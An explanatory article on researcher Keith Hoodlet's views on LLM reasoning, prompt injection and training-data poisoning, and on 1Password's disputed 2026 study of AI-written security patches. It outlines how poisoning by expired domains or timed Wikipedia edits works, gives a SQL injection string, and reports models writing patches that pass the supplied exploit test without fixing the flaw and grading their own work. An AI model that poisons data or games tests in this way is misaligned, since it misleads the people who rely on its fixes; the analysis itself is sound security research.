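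His main evidence was *GSM-Symbolic*, a 2024 paper by Apple researchers, who changed the names and numbers in school arithmetic problems and found that models' scores fell. Adding irrelevant remarks lowered scores by as much as 65%. When a problem mentioned that some kiwis were smaller than average, for example, models subtracted the small ones. The paper showed that the models of 2024 were easily distracted, but not that they were unable to reason, since people who can reason also fall for trick questions.

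The episode's reading list, preserved on ivy.fm, was more balanced than Hoodlet's statement. It included *EnIGMA*, a 2024 paper in which LLM agents solved more hacking puzzles when they had interactive tools such as a debugger. It also linked to a mailing list message by Dave Aitel, who had been writing fuzzers (programs that feed software large amounts of unusual input to find bugs) for 25 years. Aitel wrote that LLMs "reason perfectly well" in practice, and that security teams not using them widely would fall behind within a couple of years. Bounds (2025) replied on the same list, predicting that human-led vulnerability research would not last long.

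Aitel was right. Within months, OpenAI's o3 model found a previously unknown flaw in the Linux kernel. Heelan writes in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* that understanding the flaw meant working out how several simultaneous connections to a server could share the same objects. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was finding serious flaws without special tools or prompts, partly by studying past fixes, according to an account Schneier quotes in *LLMs are Getting a Lot Better and Faster at Finding and Exploiting Zero-Days* (2026). That November, the security newsletter writer Clint Gibler reported that an OpenAI system had found 948 flaws in Linux that let a user gain extra privileges.

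A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is much harder to attribute to large-scale pattern-matching than long lists of bugs are. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof on 20 November 2026 that he had found with the company's model Claude, according to the newsletter Understanding AI in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). He published it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Alpöge guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The model could not have copied the proof from its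 training data, because mathematicians had been looking for one without success for more than 160 years.

Hoodlet had used "no reasoning" to set limits on what models can do. If he replied that the process is still all statistics underneath, the phrase would describe only how a model works and wouldn't support those limits. He was still right that a system prompt can't stop prompt injection, although he had argued that this was because models don't reason. Models do reason, and prompt injection can still fool them, just as con artists fool intelligent people.

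On Application Security Weekly he claimed more narrowly that limited context windows would keep humans in charge of reviewing a system's architecture. A context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once, and in early 2025 it could confine a security check to a few files. Irregular's *The Rise of Autonomous Vulnerability Research Capabilities in LLMs* also describes earlier windows as too small for real codebases, but says this changed during 2025. Human reviewers still have an advantage on questions the code can't answer, such as whether the clerk was supposed to see appraisals.

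Hoodlet's concern about bias has held up better. Zurkus's *When AI Bias Becomes a Security Bug* describes a March 2026 study from two Athens universities, in which the framing of a proposed code change could fool AI reviewers. Even a model that reasons well can give too much weight to a reassuring label.

Hoodlet also predicted that small, specialised models running on people's own machines would win out over large ones within five to ten years, because large models would run short of human-written training data, computing power and electricity. That period has years left, but large models have not plateaued so far.

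### Disinformation and poisoned data

In that conversation Hoodlet also discussed attacks that mislead people and models. His example was the restaurant chain Cracker Barrel, whose 2025 logo change drew anger online. He said bots manufactured the outrage and fooled both the company and the news media. Bots can make a complaint look more popular than it is, but the presence of many bots would not prove that real customers' anger was fake.

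He also said that Russia's Pravda network of websites was planting falsehoods to shape the training data of future American models. A chatbot repeating a Pravda story doesn't prove this, since it may have found the story through a web search. A developer can block a bad site from search results immediately, but correcting a falsehood absorbed in training may require further training.

Poisoning training data is feasible, but Hoodlet misdescribed the best evidence for it. He told Your AI Injection that the researcher Nicholas Carlini had manipulated the training data of all the leading models for about $60 by changing Wikipedia. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), which Carlini co-wrote, gives $60 as the cost of a different attack, buying expired web addresses that two large image collections still pointed to. This would have let the buyer replace 0.01% of the images.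 The paper also describes how an attacker could time edits to Wikipedia just before it is copied for training, but Carlini and his co-authors did not make such edits.

In his notes, De Block recommends Hoodlet's essay "Life After the AI Apocalypse" and *Active Measures*, Thomas Rid's history of disinformation. He concluded that "we are the vulnerability", since AI will manipulate people one way or another.

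## 1Password and the disputed study of AI-written patches, 2026

Hoodlet joined 1Password in February 2026 as Director of Security Research and came to lead its new research team, Off-by-1 Labs. The name refers to the off-by-one error, in which code counts one too many or one too few.

In May he returned to Application Security Weekly, for episode 383, to discuss the vulnerabilities that AI was finding. He also advised people that year not to use AI for skills they want to keep. The title of his interview with Lewis, *No robots in the gym*, suggests the reason, which is that people don't get stronger when a robot lifts the weights for them. Similarly, a company that lets AI write its patches still needs someone who can tell a good patch from a bad one, and people learn to do that largely by writing patches.

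On 6 August 2026, 1Password released the team's first study, *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet. The acronym refers to patches that look like fixes but contain defects. The authors tested two leading AI models on six serious vulnerabilities and found that most of the patches failed. The study got wide press coverage and then harsh criticism, some of it from Hoodlet's former employer.

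### Choosing the vulnerabilities

Work began on 20 May. Hoodlet told Bressers (2026), in *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*, that defenders were worried about Mythos, an Anthropic model that is good at finding vulnerabilities. They expected a growing number of reports and would want AI to help them write the patches. Anthropic was promoting Project Glasswing to secure software this way, and OpenAI was promoting Project Daybreak.

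Earlier tests had often used vulnerabilities that were six to eighteen months old. By then a model's training data may include the published fix, so the model may score well just by reproducing it. Hoodlet's team therefore chose vulnerabilities disclosed between 26 March and 12 May 2026. All were in widely used open-source software, and the maintainers had already fixed them. Each fix had to involve several files, functions or routes through the code.

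The team chose vulnerabilities in the following software:

- the Linux kernel, where a flaw called Copy Fail lets an ordinary user of a machine gain extra privileges
- Google Chrome
- Exim, a mail server
- Apache ActiveMQ, which passes messages between programs
- Spring AI, a toolkit for building AI into Java applications
- Gemini CLI, Google's AI assistant for the command line

The flaws averaged 9.1 on the industry's ten-point severity scale. These are the flaws a company most wants to fix quickly, but they are much harder to fix than the faulty login page, which needs a change of only a line or two.

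The team stated its prediction in two different ways. In the paper, the team says it expected models to leave the vulnerability open or add a new one more than 30% of the time. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), the post that accompanies the paper, gives the hypothesis as a success rate above 67%. The results confirm the paper's version and refute the post's. A prediction made in advance is useful only if its wording stays fixed, so the inconsistency is a lapse, though it doesn't affect the measurements.

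### How the study worked

The models were OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, each with the guardrails its maker sets for approved security work. The team left both on their default effort settings, which control how much a model reasons before it answers. The default was medium for ChatGPT and high for Claude.

Each model worked in three ways. It wrote a patch in one go, wrote one and improved it with the help of an automatic check, or explored the code freely. For each vulnerability the team also wrote nine prompts, imitating developers who write in different styles and know more or less about the problem. Some prompts gave correct advice about the fix, some gave none, and some gave plausible advice that was wrong. As in his tests for bias, Hoodlet wanted many repetitions, so the team ran each combination 20 times:

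3 ways of working × 9 prompts × 20 runs × 6 vulnerabilities × 2 models = 6,480 patches

The team also checked the record of each run for signs that the model had looked up the maintainers' own fix. They excluded the 400 flagged runs from the results, leaving 6,080.

The two models also did the grading. The model that had written a patch graded it in a fresh session, the other model graded it too, and the team averaged the two grades. The graders used the maintainers' fix as their standard. Each patch went into one of five classes, which the faulty login page can illustrate:

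| Result | What it would mean on the login page | Share of patches |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, nothing else changed | The patch sends the visitor's text to the database separately from the command | 26.0% |
| Fixed, but behaviour changed | It does the same, but also refuses apostrophes, so Ms O'Brien can't log in | 20.1% |
| Not fixed | It only refuses names that contain two dashes | 49.4% |
| Fixed, but new vulnerability added | It sends the text separately, but writes everyone's password to a log file | 2.4% |
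| Not fixed, and new vulnerability added | It refuses two dashes and writes the passwords to a log file | 2.1% |

1Password gives the first two shares and a total of 53.9% for the other three. Yamashita (2026), a Japanese account of the study titled *AI生成の“修正パッチ”、4回に3回は「欠陥あり」*, adds that 51.5% of patches left the original vulnerability open and 4.5% added a new one. The last three shares in the table are calculated from those totals by subtraction. New vulnerabilities were fairly rare by the study's count, and nearly all the failures were incomplete fixes.

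Yamashita explains that models often closed the route that the supplied test attacked but missed a neighbouring route to the same flaw, or overlooked related code in another file. Wrong advice in the prompt also reduced the share of clean patches, from 24.7% with no advice about the fix to 7.4% with a plausible but wrong fix. Some models followed the wrong advice even after their own tools had found evidence against it.

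The averages hide large differences between the six vulnerabilities. With 6,080 patches, the team could measure the average for these six precisely, but six is a small sample of complex vulnerabilities, and another six might have given a quite different average.

### Fragile fixes and the 17% figure

More than a third of the patches in the table's first two rows were also fragile, meaning they blocked access to the dangerous part of the program without removing it. In Spring AI, a visitor's text could reach a component that evaluates it as code. Both models often "escaped" certain characters, marking them so the component would treat them as ordinary text. This stops the known attack, but an attacker who finds a character the models didn't escape may still succeed. A correct fix replaces the component with a restricted one that can't run harmful commands.

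According to 1Password's *Off-by-1 Labs*, 17% of all AI-generated patches fix the vulnerability "in a robust manner". This figure appears to count only fixes that also left the program's behaviour unchanged, because two-thirds of 26.0% is about 17%, while two-thirds of all the patches in the first two rows would be about 31%. Treating 17% as the share of patches that permanently fix the vulnerability, whether or not they change the program's behaviour, would therefore underestimate that share by almost half.

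### Wrong advice and banned tests

On 15 September Trail of Bits published a post called "1Password's AI patching benchmark is misleading". Wheeler summarizes its main points in *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, a guide for developers from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body. According to the guide, Trail of Bits objected that some prompts told the models to apply the wrong fix, that some forbade testing, and that the 1Password team never tried the highest reasoning settings.

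Testing wrong advice is reasonable, because developers do misdiagnose their own bugs, but including those runs in the headline average is less reasonable, since the figure then depends on how many misleading prompts the team chose to write. 1Password's post now gives separate figures. When the models had only correct information, 31% of their patches were clean, compared with 15% when they were given the wrong cause or the wrong direction for a fix. The misleading prompts therefore lowered the headline figure by about five points, but the models did badly even without them.

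1Password has no such answer on testing and effort. It says the team modelled the default settings and cost limits that developers plausibly work with, and concedes that these "may have limited" what the tools could do. Many developers do keep the defaults, but a company facing a critical flaw in its mail server would surely pay for more reasoning and let the model run its tests. The study doesn't show how much that would help.

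Trail of Bits also did its own count, leaving out patches that seemed to copy the maintainers' fix. It found that 2,634 of the remaining 3,067 patches (86%) blocked the exploit supplied with the vulnerability, a much easier standard than a full fix.

On the login page, the supplied exploit would be the name `alice' --`. A patch that refuses any name containing two dashes blocks it and passes the test. An attacker can then type `alice' OR 'a'='b` as the name and anything at all as the password, say `x`. The careless page builds this command:

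`SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = 'alice' OR 'a'='b' AND password = 'x'`

Databases evaluate AND before OR, so this query matches a record if the username is alice, or if the password is x and a equals b. Alice's record meets the first condition, so the attacker gets in. The patch blocks the exploit but doesn't fix the vulnerability.

So 86% and 1Password's figures can both be right, especially since Trail of Bits counted only about half as many patches. Wheeler treats 86% as an upper limit and says Trail of Bits does too. Pogorelec (2026), in *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem*, reports that other researchers have also found that AI tools can stop a crash without fixing the bug behind it, and that benchmark scores often miss the difference.

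### Models marking their own work

Davi Ottenheimer criticised the study's grading in flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password*. He pointed out that the models being tested also did the grading, so the results would miss any flaw the models tend to overlook. The paper reports that the automatic grades matched the authors' review only 65.9% of the time. Some disagreements may have been minor, such as whether a working fix had changed the program's behaviour, but the rate is still poor for grading that produced every headline number.

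The maintainers' fixes were also an unreliable standard. The first official fix for Copy Fail contained an off-by-one error, which the kernel's maintainers corrected in their next change. The graders had only the faulty version. By Ottenheimer's account of the paper, 248 of 783 AI patches for Copy Fail reproduced the error, and the graders noticed 24 of them. Counting the other 224 would raise the share of patches that add a vulnerability from 4.5% to as much as 8%. If the graders had passed all 224 as clean fixes, the clean share would fall from 26% to about 22%. Many of the Chrome patches also moved the vulnerability to another part of the code, and the graders called it fixed.

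These errors make the models look better than they were, whereas Trail of Bits complained that the study understated what the models could do. Ottenheimer still accepts the finding about wrong advice, because the drop is too large for bad grading to explain.

His charge of disinformation is harder to accept. The grading failures he cited came from the paper itself, and its authors released all the patches so that others could check them. But they knew that the graders had missed hundreds of bad patches, and they should have said so next to the 26% figure in both the abstract and the post, because most readers and journalists read no further.

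Ottenheimer also objected that the study has no human baseline. Nobody gave the same six vulnerabilities to human programmers under the same conditions, so the results can't show that people would do better. The kernel's maintainers got Copy Fail wrong on their first attempt. Ottenheimer adds the case of freenginx, a web server whose maintainers replaced a Trail of Bits patch with their own, which an attacker could use to crash the program. Two examples are too few to estimate how often people succeed, but they are a good reason to measure it.

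### Scholarship and interests

Hussain (2026), who had worked at Trail of Bits, focused more on standards in *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*. Hussain found a passage that treats 2.8 as roughly 4 and a diagram caption that refers to missing asterisks. These errors are embarrassing but don't change the results.

The complaint about citations is more serious. The authors wrote that there was "very little prior work" in their area and cited 19 sources, mostly company blog posts. They did not cite AutoPatchBench, Meta's benchmark for AI patching. PatchBench, a paper on the subject from about the same time, cites 73 works. The team might have learned about known pitfalls in this kind of research by reading more widely, and Hussain names a conference paper that lists them.

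Hussain also objected to the authors' use of "peer review" for comments from three people in the industry. 1Password thanks Casey Ellis, Jason Haddix and Mike Shema for reviewing the work. Ellis and Haddix understand bug reports very well, but Hoodlet knew them from Bugcrowd, so they were hardly independent of him. An academic reviewer would probably have asked about the missing literature.

Both sides had something to gain. All three authors had come to 1Password from Trail of Bits, OpenAI's partner in Patch the Planet, a project to fix open-source software with AI. The paper uses two patches from that project as a case study in what can go wrong, so Trail of Bits was defending its own work, and OpenAI's, against former employees. Hussain notes that other companies took part in the project and that the paper mentions only Trail of Bits engineers.

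1Password doesn't sell a rival patching tool, so it had no direct reason to want the models to fail. But it had a new research team to publicise, and the page that shows the team's figures also offers product demonstrations. Anyone can check the patches, which is a better way to judge the figures than weighing either side's interests.

### The press and the revised paper

The authors said plainly that the study covered only complex vulnerabilities, but Wheeler found that news summaries often left this out. CyberScoop reported that generative AI is more likely to produce a bad patch than to close a vulnerability, and mentioned only afterwards that the six vulnerabilities were "high-complexity". When the study was released, Hoodlet told SecurityBrief UK that the aim was to give defenders the tools and methods to get better results.

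The criticism doesn't seem to have turned everyone against the paper. Bressers published his interview with Hoodlet on 12 October, four weeks after the Trail of Bits post, and praised the study as "very scientific" and "a breath of fresh air". Hussain and other researchers had dismissed it as slop when they read it in August.

Hussain had asked for a correction or a retraction, and 1Password issued a revised paper on 26 October. The titles of the paper and the post now limit the claim to "Complex, Novel Vulnerabilities". The headline percentages are unchanged, and the post doesn't mention the grading failures or the missing citations. 1Password says Hoodlet is an author of the August paper and not of the October updates, but doesn't explain why.

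### Whether AI patches are worth reviewing

In OpenSSF's advice to developers, Wheeler tells them not to presume that AI can correctly fix every vulnerability, since even the best systems can struggle with complex ones. He also reports the authors' view that applying AI to such flaws may be a poor use of resources, because people would spend most of their time rejecting bad patches.

An attempt cost $2.11 with ChatGPT and $2.81 with Claude, including the automatic check. At a 26% success rate, a company would need about four attempts for each clean patch, or roughly $10 in fees. Having an engineer find the clean one costs more. Mierczuk and colleagues argue that anyone who understands the code well enough to judge a patch could usually have written a good one. That is probably true of the Linux kernel, where the maintainers missed a counting error in an official fix. It is less true when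 patches can be judged mostly by testing. Anthropic told 1Password that patches need to be checked by running the code, with experts as the final reviewers.

Anthropic and OpenAI have released newer models since the study, so its percentages describe the models of mid-2026. Off-by-1 Labs published its software, and a full repeat would cost about $16,000 at last summer's prices. It would also need six new vulnerabilities, because the fixes for the old ones have been public long enough for a newer model to have learned them.
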